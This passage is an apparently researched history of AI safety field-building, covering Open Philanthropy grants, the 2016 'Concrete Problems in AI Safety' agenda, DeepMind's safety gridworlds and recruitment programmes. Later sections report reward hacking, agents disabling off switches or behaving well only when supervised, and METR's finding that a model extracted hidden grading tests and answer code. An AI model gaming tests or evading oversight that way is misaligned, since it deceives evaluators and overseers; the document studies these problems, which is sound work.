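| Law and economics | Gave at least $4.45 million to university programmes in 1985–89 | It became part of mainstream legal scholarship | Original research was unusually easy to do |
| Geriatrics in the US | The Hartford Foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012 | The field grew much faster than it otherwise would have | Nobody knows how efficiently it spent the money |
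| Environmentalism in the US | Foundations gave many groups their first money, and small donors gave much of the rest | Concern and membership rose enormously in the 1960s and 1970s | Most of the growth seems to have been spontaneous |
| Cryonics | Advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work | Companies have preserved about 250 people since the 1960s | It may simply not be feasible |

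Bioethics comes closest to what Dewey hoped for. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. With help from philanthropists, scholars from other subjects, often theologians and philosophers, had begun to work on the questions doctors were neglecting. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics in Washington grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and court cases took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready and had a large and lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser thought the field would probably have grown much more slowly without its early funders.

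He also pointed out that people still debate whether the bioethicists' influence was good. Many doctors resented it, and early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new treatments. A funder that tracked the growth of bioethics would have counted it a success without learning whether patients were better off.

In the 1970s, donors to the conservative legal movement in the United States spent millions of dollars on law firms that won few important cases. A critical report in 1980 persuaded many of them to move their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network for conservative law students and lawyers. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser followed, thought the donors had benefited from relying on their own judgement of people and ideas instead of narrow measurements. That is a reason not to judge a field's progress by counting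 researchers, but only if the donors' judgement is good.

### How to annoy the neighbours

The two clearest disappointments were cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Muehlhauser found that advocates of both had made similar mistakes. They appealed to the general public before they had done much scientific work. They got plenty of media attention, which irritated scientists in the nearest established fields, who thought their own work deserved it more. The advocates were also dismissive of those scientists, who were best placed to help them.

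The scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

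In 2014, AI safety was uncomfortably similar to both of these fields. It had a bestselling book and the support of several celebrities, but very few papers that machine-learning researchers would have recognised as technical work. Muehlhauser's account therefore supports Open Philanthropy's decision to court researchers and FLI's decision to keep the press out of its Puerto Rico conference.

But he was very uncertain whether the quarrels had done much to slow cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which might have grown slowly only because their central claims were doubtful. Bioethics was the only field he had examined fairly thoroughly. The other accounts were quick impressions, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He had also chosen cases partly because good histories of them existed, and few people write histories of fields that never got started.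 If the usual methods had failed unnoticed in dozens of other subjects, his study would probably have missed most of them.

### What Karnofsky was afraid of

Karnofsky had worried about annoying researchers too. He thought that drawing attention to AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media stories, and that these could lead governments to regulate too early. At the time he believed regulation would probably do harm, by delaying useful, low-risk systems or by driving research underground or abroad. Researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He was especially wary of paying people to talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible.

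A year earlier, GiveWell had guessed that funding the area would, on balance, reduce the danger of premature regulation. It reasoned that more careful thought about policy should produce better policy, and that governments might see less need to step in if computer scientists visibly took the risks seriously. Not everyone in AI safety would now share the aim of keeping regulators away.

Karnofsky worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community were an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. He had reason to worry, since he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from FHI, and Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI. In the May 2016 post, Karnofsky presented Dewey's connections as an advantage, because a funder that might do harm by accident should know everyone involved. They were an advantage, but such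 well-connected people also tend to hear the same arguments repeatedly. The best remedy was to listen to sceptics, but some declined to talk, and they may have been the ones he most needed to hear from.

He listed other ways he might be wrong. Planning for such distant risks might be futile, or catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look like a waste. He still thought the work was worth the risk.

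### Ten years later

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, considers its funding of the field a success. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. The claim is generous for 2015, when its main contribution was to add about $1.2 million to a programme that Musk had funded and FLI had designed. It is easier to defend for later years.

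Berger recalled that the early grants seemed highly speculative, and that Coefficient Giving was short of talented people and lacked a clear strategy. The grants went mainly to new research centres and to talent pipelines (programmes that take people from first interest to full-time work), because the field was so small that there was little else to fund. Berger, who worked on other causes for most of that time, had doubted that AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He now admits that people who expected rapid progress in AI have made much more accurate predictions than he has, which supports Karnofsky's decision to take a 20-year timeline seriously.

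By his account, Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that a lack of useful research directions was no longer the main obstacle to technical safety work. More capable AI systems had made experiments more practical, and the field now needed money and people. Coefficient Giving raised its spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The sceptics of 2014 had said that research would become easier once there was something to experiment on, and they seem to have been right about that. But these events also support the case for field-building, since somebody had to be ready to spend the money well.

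Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued in a personal post, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, that programmes which bring people into the field remain badly underrated, even though the team responsible for them gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya had worked half-time on technical grants and half-time on recruitment in 2021, and had come to think the recruitment team was several times as effective, perhaps ten times. Asya now thinks the difference is smaller, because there are better technical projects to fund.

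The main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists.

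This is good evidence that such programmes affect what people do. It is better than a headcount because the respondents said what had influenced them. But the funder was surveying people it already considered promising, so the survey can't show whether their work was any good or what they would have done otherwise. One of the colleagues Asya quoted in support credited a Coefficient Giving grant and a fellowship with helping them start a career in AI governance much sooner, but would probably have ended up there anyway.

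## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 research agenda

In May 2016 Karnofsky argued that it would be hard to build a community of safety researchers without concrete technical problems for them to work on. The following month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five such problems for people already working in machine learning. It reviewed earlier research on each and suggested experiments.

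A paper like this can recruit people whom a conference or a grant would never reach. A doctoral student who finished *Superintelligence* in 2015 and wanted to help had no obvious next step. She needed a problem that fitted her skills, an experiment she could finish in a few months, and a supervisor who would accept the topic. A research agenda can supply the problem and the experiment, and well-known authors make the supervisor easier to persuade. It also costs almost nothing per reader, whereas FLI had spent $6.7 million on 37 projects in its first round of grants.

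### Six authors and a funder

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student at Stanford. Machine-learning students wanted to work at these places, but few would have wanted to work at MIRI or FHI.

The authors also had close ties to the people trying to build the field. Amodei had advised GiveWell and helped choose FLI's grants. Christiano's FLI grant supported him while he worked on the paper. Steinhardt had won FLI money for a summer school. In his proposal, which appears in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, he argued that AI's effect on society would depend partly on what sort of people became AI researchers.

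Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks were, or what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Students could therefore learn from his post what to work on and who might fund it. But his praise was not independent, since he was recommending work by his own advisers, who had thanked him in the paper for helpful discussions.

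The rest of the acknowledgements probably did more for the paper's standing. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, had given detailed feedback, and few machine-learning researchers could have dismissed all three as outsiders.

### The wrong objective

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design of a system goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or the right objective but one that is impractical to check often. Even with a good objective, the system may do harm because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. They illustrated the paper's five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

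*Negative side effects* happen when the objective omits things people care about. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn the most reward. Suppose the robot must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it loses nothing by breaking the vase, and the straight route is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

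One proposed remedy is to penalise change in general. A simple version is

score = task reward − λ × *d*(*s*, *s*₀)

where *d* measures how far the present state of the room, *s*, is from its initial state, *s*₀, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A robot with this score would resist every change to the room, including changes that people made. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The choice of *d* causes trouble too, because a spinning fan is either constantly changing or not changing at all, depending on how the designer describes it.

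"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed testing such penalties on a robot in a simulated room full of vases. The vases would be in new places each time, and the task reward would not depend on them. If the robot still learned to walk around them, the penalty would have captured something general.

*Reward hacking* happens when a system finds an easy solution that meets the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by turning off its camera. Ordinary training encourages this because the learning algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces cheating as readily as a legitimate method that earns the same reward.

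Amodei and colleagues argued that such mistakes have general causes beyond careless design. A designer can usually reward only what the sensors report, which may differ from the state of the room. A measure may also stop tracking success once something optimises it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, offices where the robot uses more bleach may be cleaner, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. They also cited a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm, set the task of designing a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

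Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible defences and thought none of them complete. One was the tripwire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in the system and monitor. If the system exploits the weakness, the designers know something is wrong and can stop the system. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the tripwire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

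### An objective that is too costly to check

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training a system well when people can judge its work only occasionally. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It could ask the user about every object, but the constant questions would make it impractical. So its designers train it on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible or the user looks pleased. The robot then learns to satisfy those signals even where they differ from what the user would say after a careful look.

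Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward only some of the time but has to do well throughout. As a first experiment, they suggested the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of attempts, so that the system would see about 100 scores in 1,000 attempts. A crude learner would ignore the other 900 attempts, while a better one would use the 100 scores to learn which visible signs predict a good result, then estimate the missing scores from those signs. The test is whether it learns nearly as fast as a system that sees all 1,000 scores. Christiano, Amodei and others soon took up a related idea, learning from human preferences.

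### Harm from learning

Amodei and colleagues thought *safe exploration* was probably the most studied of the five problems. A learning system has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them are dangerous. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. A common training method picks a random action some of the time. If, to use invented figures, it does so on 10 per cent of steps and one in ten of the available actions is disastrous, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent per step and about 63 per cent over 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A disaster in a video game loses only a few points, but a crash may damage a robot helicopter beyond repair.

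One remedy is to let the system explore freely only where it can recover. A drone flying high enough can try odd manoeuvres because a person or a backup program has time to take over. Amodei and colleagues also wanted a collection of small simulated worlds with different hazards that a clever learner could foresee.

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. The robot might learn on a factory floor that harsh chemicals work well, then use them in an office. Training reduces errors on the training data, but it doesn't ensure that the system will do well in other conditions, or even detect that conditions have changed. Amodei had encountered the problem in speech recognition. In an interview Conn published in August 2016, Amodei said that a system could do very well on clear recordings of Americans without strong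 accents, and terribly on accented or noisy speech.

If the right answer for any given input stays the same, designers can partly correct for the shift by giving each training example *x* a weight of

*p*\*(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is how common such examples were in training and *p*\* is how common they are in use. Suppose noisy recordings made up 10 per cent of the training data but make up half of what users say. Each noisy recording then counts five times. If they made up only 0.1 per cent, each would count 500 times, and a handful of recordings would decide the result. If there were none, no weighting would help.

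Amodei and colleagues therefore also suggested a more modest goal: train a speech system on a standard dataset and try to make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions were poor. The system could then refer to a person the cases where it was probably wrong.

### Making safety look like machine learning

The broken vase, like the robot vacuum cleaner in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's research priorities, is a small version of Bostrom's paperclip factory, and researchers could study it whatever they thought about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues called the whole subject "accidents" and mentioned superintelligent agents mainly to explain that nobody needed to invoke them. They thought extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

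"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned MIRI and FHI in a short passage on the "futurist community", and credited MIRI with studying several of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". This distanced the agenda somewhat from MIRI's reputation while still directing interested readers to MIRI's papers. The agenda also ended its account of each problem with proposed experiments, which the research priorities had mostly lacked.

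"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited about 170 works, drawing heavily on ordinary machine learning, statistics and control theory. This made the subject look established, but it also made it easier for researchers working on safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had large literatures, to relabel the same work as AI safety. There was much less prior research on side effects and reward hacking, so the agenda was more likely to prompt new work on them. Amodei and colleagues admitted that their ideas on these two problems were preliminary.

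Google's publicity followed the same approach. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on the company's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems. The day before, OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), had called them "very practical" and mentioned that OpenAI Gym, its public collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, already included some of them. A problem can be both minor and practical, and the best one for recruiting does little damage today but is something a student can reproduce on a computer.

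### Amodei's answer to "too early"

In the summer of 2016, Conn watched four White House symposia on AI. Researchers there repeatedly said that nobody needed to worry about advanced AI yet, but many of them mentioned problems with control, transparency and bias when describing their own work. Conn then published the interview of Amodei, who had just moved to OpenAI, by Seth Baum, the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

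Amodei explained that existing technical work on safety was scattered among subfields that rarely referred to one another, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about machines far beyond any that existed. He wanted to work between these two approaches. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what might happen if an extremely powerful system had problems such as side effects and reward hacking, so he preferred to start with versions of these problems that he could test. He most valued the "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers guess how a system might fail, test the guess, and revise it. He was glad that others were thinking about the extreme cases and called his disagreement with them tactical.

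This is a good answer to Ng's complaint that he did not know how anyone could work on the problem productively. It only partly answers the claim that early results will not apply to later systems. Amodei said he hoped that work on current systems would help researchers understand future ones, but he had no evidence yet that the same remedies would work for both. Even if they did not, the research would still be useful for current systems, for example in building a speech recogniser that can detect when its output is unreliable.

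Amodei said the reaction was more positive than he had expected. Etzioni, who had dismissed fears about AI a year earlier, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought many doubts like Etzioni's had come from vagueness about what anyone could do. He also said that since he joined OpenAI, a number of people, some new to machine learning and some not, had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

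Amodei's account is direct but thin evidence of recruitment. He was describing the reception of his own paper and gave no numbers, and some of these people may have been looking for such work already. Etzioni's praise is better evidence of legitimacy, because he had no reason to flatter the authors. But he was endorsing the questions, and nothing in his remark suggests he had come to fear superintelligence.

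### From suggestions to a test suite

The clearest follow-up came from DeepMind seventeen months later. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and released the code. Some of the worlds closely resemble experiments proposed in the 2016 agenda.

| Problem in the 2016 agenda | World built in 2017 | How the agent can fail |
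|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A box blocks the way to the goal | It pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck |
| Reward hacking | A boat race | It moves back and forth over one reward tile and never finishes a lap |
| Reward hacking | A tomato garden | It puts a bucket over its head, so that every plant looks watered |
| Safe exploration | An island | It walks into the water while it is still learning |
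| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava | It takes its usual route after the bridge has moved by one cell |
| Scalable oversight | None | Leike and colleagues found this too hard to express as a grid |

Each world has two scores. The agent sees the reward, *R*, and learns from it. Only the researchers see the performance score, *R*\*, which measures what they really want. Worlds where the two scores differ test whether the agent can do the right thing despite an incomplete objective, while the others test whether it copes with hazards or changes.

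In the box world, an agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses five of the grids, lists the scores for two routes. The short route earns a visible reward of 45, but its *R*\* is only 35 because it leaves the box in a corner. The longer route earns 43 on both scores. An agent that follows its visible reward therefore takes the short route, gaining two points of reward but losing eight on *R*\*, the score that counts.

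Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps at a time. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward well, but they did badly on the hidden score, *R*\*, where the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has any way to learn about a goal it cannot see. The results were useful mainly as a baseline for others to beat. They argued that grading an agent on a hidden score is not unfair, because people who deploy real systems will often fail to write down everything they want.

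Later researchers examined the 2016 proposals in detail and found a new fault in one of them. A system that tries to keep the world as it would have been without the system may finish its task and then undo the benefit, because the benefit is also a change. These researchers accepted the agenda's definition of the problem and argued about the solution, which is a good sign that the agenda had influenced the field's norms.

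The gridworlds paper is much weaker evidence about recruitment. Three of its eight authors, Legg, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, had given detailed feedback on the 2016 agenda before it came out. Leike and colleagues also credited safe exploration and distributional shift to older papers, so they would probably have known about both problems without the agenda.

Other researchers kept using the grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed them among the field's benchmarks beside Safety Gym, a more realistic set in which simulated robots have to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao rewrote all nine worlds as text to test language models. They also cited the 2016 agenda, but for general points, such as that rewards are often imperfect stand-ins for what people want. A citation count treats a reference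 like that the same as the detailed criticism by Leike and colleagues, so even a very large count would not show how many people had worked on the problems.

Many other readers used the agenda as an introduction. In 2017, the 80,000 Hours careers podcast presented Amodei as the agenda's co-lead author in its episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A computing blog's summary, *Concrete problems in AI safety*, praised the agenda's lack of sensationalism, and a commenter noted that Robert Miles was making a YouTube series about it. In *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Sodhani (2018) still considered it one of the most important pieces on the subject. These uses produced no new results, but students usually need an introduction to a field before they can do research in it.

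### What the agenda left out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems, found a real case that fitted each definition, and looked for what the definitions missed. Their criticism applies to the agenda's decision to sort accidents by which stage of technical design failed. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system developed for different patients, and has cut the staff who might have noticed its errors. "Distributional shift" accurately describes the errors, but leaves out the hospital's decisions to buy the system and cut the staff.

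Amodei and colleagues deliberately limited their subject, listing privacy, fairness, misuse and policy as neighbouring topics and calling research on them urgent. That is a reasonable defence of one paper's scope, but it is weaker for a paper that introduced so many people to the field, because some of them may have concluded that preventing accidents is entirely a job for engineers.

People who worried about superintelligence had a different reason to be dissatisfied. If Scott Alexander was right that some designs might fail only once they surpassed people, Amodei's feedback loop would stop working just when it mattered most. Bostrom had described a similar danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and changes once it is strong. None of the five problems covers this directly. Amodei and colleagues came closest in their warning about tripwires. They mentioned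 only in passing that it is difficult to build a system that lets people switch it off.

But the agenda did not keep researchers from studying these questions. Leike and colleagues added a world for each. In one, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is away, so an agent that maximises its reward learns to avoid the shortcut only when the supervisor is there. Both worlds are crude, since the agent learns from repeated punishment and does not work out for itself that it is being tested. Even so, they turned two of the hardest questions into experiments that a graduate student could run on a laptop. If the 2016 agenda had opened with the treacherous turn, it might never have won over readers like Etzioni.

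### Reward hacking in 2026

Ten years after the agenda, reward hacking remains unsolved. Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the boat race. It ended up stepping back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, and continued after noting in its written reasoning that it was doing so. They had not told the models the purpose of the race, which explains some of the failures. When they told a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22, about half the maximum. They also trained smaller models directly on several of the grids. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

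The problem also affects leading models on more realistic work. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in a test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

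As a result, METR could not measure the model properly. It normally estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but it is very unlikely to have pushed METR to exaggerate how much its model cheated.

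METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would be more worried if future models seemed to cheat much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Amodei and colleagues had similarly warned in 2016 that an AI system might learn to avoid tripwires.

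## How new researchers were recruited and trained

The 2016 agenda gave students problems to work on, but a student also needs a supervisor, several years of funding and somewhere to present results. Dewey compared the mutual dependence of professors, students and workshops to a chicken-and-egg problem. Even workshops had to wait for interested professors and students to organise them.

Open Philanthropy tried to break this deadlock by funding professors and students. MIRI, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours and the AI companies recruited people in other ways, some of which did not involve universities.

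### Russell's centre and Bengio's laboratory

Dewey started with professors. He found Open Philanthropy's interests hard to explain to academics, so he gave some of them planning grants and talked with them and their students about where their interests overlapped with his. He also invited grantees and possible grantees to a workshop and asked them to give talks on AI alignment. They took to the subject quickly, exploring ideas close to their earlier research but from what Dewey thought was a more useful angle. After one workshop, it was unclear whether this was the start of a real change of direction or a milder form of relabelling.

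The largest academic grant went to Stuart Russell. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, he received $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with three Berkeley colleagues, two professors from Cornell and two from Michigan. Open Philanthropy hoped that CHAI would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, and that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure its place in machine learning.

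Open Philanthropy's grant probably caused CHAI to open when it did. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had committed most of this money or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantially more. He had also asked NSF for $7–10 million. If NSF had agreed, CHAI might have opened a year or so later without the grant.

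Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast for the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Writing this down in advance was good practice, but a centre could meet both conditions without training any students.

In July 2020, CHAI (2020) announced new positions for three students it had trained. Rohin Shah was going to DeepMind, Jaime Fernández Fisac had become an assistant professor at Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell would become one at MIT. As professors, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell could supervise students of their own, which Dewey's plan needed. The jobs came four years after the grant, even though all three had begun their doctorates before CHAI existed.

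In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*). Its 2021 renewal provided $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice as much per year as the first grant (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*).

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), Yoshua Bengio's research group. Open Philanthropy explained in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) that it made the grant mainly because Bengio was unusually well placed to build a talent pipeline, since many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent some time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or companies.

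The main constraint on AI safety research at Mila, in Montreal, was a lack of people who wanted to do it, and a larger grant would not have produced them immediately. Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for AI safety, and his colleagues Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup said they could use $200,000 between them. Open Philanthropy gave them the full amount. Google had granted $3.36 million to a team at Mila the previous November, according to *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

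Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy still let him and his students choose their own projects, but warned that it would probably not renew the grant in 2020 if half or more of the money went to research it did not find promising. This was a sensible precaution against relabelling. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records another grant to Mila of $2 million over two years.

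It is unclear who had persuaded Bengio, whom Open Philanthropy was counting on to recruit students. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter remembered him as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited FLI's 2017 conference with changing his mind. Another credited David Krueger, one of his doctoral students, who ran AI safety meetups at Mila. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be true. Krueger later became a professor, first at Cambridge and then in Montreal. Bengio made AI safety his main work only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

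### A fellowship that followed the student

With an ordinary research grant, the professor holds the money and the student works on whatever it pays for. A fellowship belongs to the student, so a professor can take on a fellow who wants to study AI safety without raising money for the project. This removes one obstacle in Dewey's puzzle. Dewey also expected many of the best ideas to come from doctoral students, who have more time to explore different problems.

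He announced the plan in 2017 and chose the first fellows in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants, and gives the cost as about $1,245,000 over five years. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives it as $1,135,000. When Asya Bergal invited new applications in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), fellows received $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition and fees, for up to five years.

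Three of Open Philanthropy's first seven fellows worked on something close to AI safety, judging by their short biographies. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make learning systems provably reliable, Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn without taking dangerous actions, and Ruth Fong studied how neural networks represent images. The others worked on subjects such as language and games. Open Philanthropy chose fellows for their ability and their interest in AI's long-term effects, then let them decide what research would help most.

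Some of the fellows would have had good careers in AI without the fellowship. Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Having them as fellows may have made AI safety look more respectable to other students.

The fellowship soon became much harder to win. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists eight fellows chosen from more than 175 applicants, and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) lists ten chosen from more than 380. For 2021, Good Ventures reported five fellows from more than 397 applicants, or about one in eighty. The eleven fellows in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) brought the total to about forty students over five years, at a cost of roughly $9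 million.

The fellowship turned away far more interested students than it supported. Open Philanthropy helped a few others individually. In 2018 it spent about $159,000 on scholarships for two early-career researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*.

### Two weeks with MIRI

MIRI trained people outside universities. In July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught reasoning skills, ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, free to those invited. The following year's programme lasted 16 days. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to start-up founders and assistant professors. They spent four days on a CFAR retreat, then took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and worked on research together for three days.

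In about two weeks, people without a place on a doctoral programme could find out whether they liked the work, and MIRI could see how well they did it. MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. If that programme was about the same size as the next one, MIRI took on roughly a fifth of the participants, which is a lot for three weeks of teaching.

MIRI trained people mostly for its own kind of research. It wanted researchers who could turn part of a difficult philosophical problem into mathematics, which is a rare skill. Participants who did not join MIRI had learned an agenda that hardly any university or company was pursuing. They may still have benefited from the problem-solving skills, which MIRI called the programme's primary focus.

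MIRI later tried to reach people who already had jobs. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 for stipends and guidance to help programmers change careers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. MIRI and CFAR also ran short workshops for computer scientists, which mostly stopped after MIRI ended the research programmes it had been recruiting for.

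### 80,000 Hours and the shortage of places

80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a typical career, uses its website, podcast and individual coaching to try to change which jobs people apply for. It does not train anyone, but it has encouraged many of its readers to consider AI safety.

One example, from a story collected by Asya, is Catherine, who now works on AI governance. Catherine found 80,000 Hours while searching the internet for career advice before university. At Oxford, Catherine joined the effective altruism group and argued about AI safety with friends there, one of whom recommended a summer fellowship. Catherine then did a second fellowship, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), before taking a job at Open Philanthropy. Catherine found the GovAI fellowship more helpful than the first because of the people there and the chance to develop independent views.

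Career advice is easy to give to many people, but it does not create positions for them. If 80,000 Hours had persuaded another hundred students to apply for the first doctoral fellowship, Open Philanthropy would still have had seven places. The fellows might have been slightly better, but a hundred more applicants would have been rejected. In the early years, career advice was therefore most useful to people who could get into an ordinary machine-learning programme or company and work on safety from there.

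### Why Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million

Unlike universities, AI companies could offer high salaries, large amounts of computing power, and colleagues who were building the most capable systems. They also cared less about qualifications. Chris Olah, for example, was a researcher at Google Brain without a university degree. Jan Leike took a more conventional route, writing his doctoral dissertation on reinforcement learning under Marcus Hutter and then joining the Future of Humanity Institute as a machine-learning research fellow. By 2017 he was at DeepMind, where he led the gridworlds paper. He moved to OpenAI in 2021. In May 2024 he resigned, publicly complaining that it was neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic.

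In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made its own large investment in a company laboratory, as this comparison with its academic programmes shows:

| Grant | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| Mila, 2017 | $2.4 million | 4 years | $0.6 million |
| First fellowship class, 2018 | $1.25 million | 5 years | $0.25 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |

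OpenAI, then still a non-profit, had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this involvement rather than from how OpenAI spent the money.

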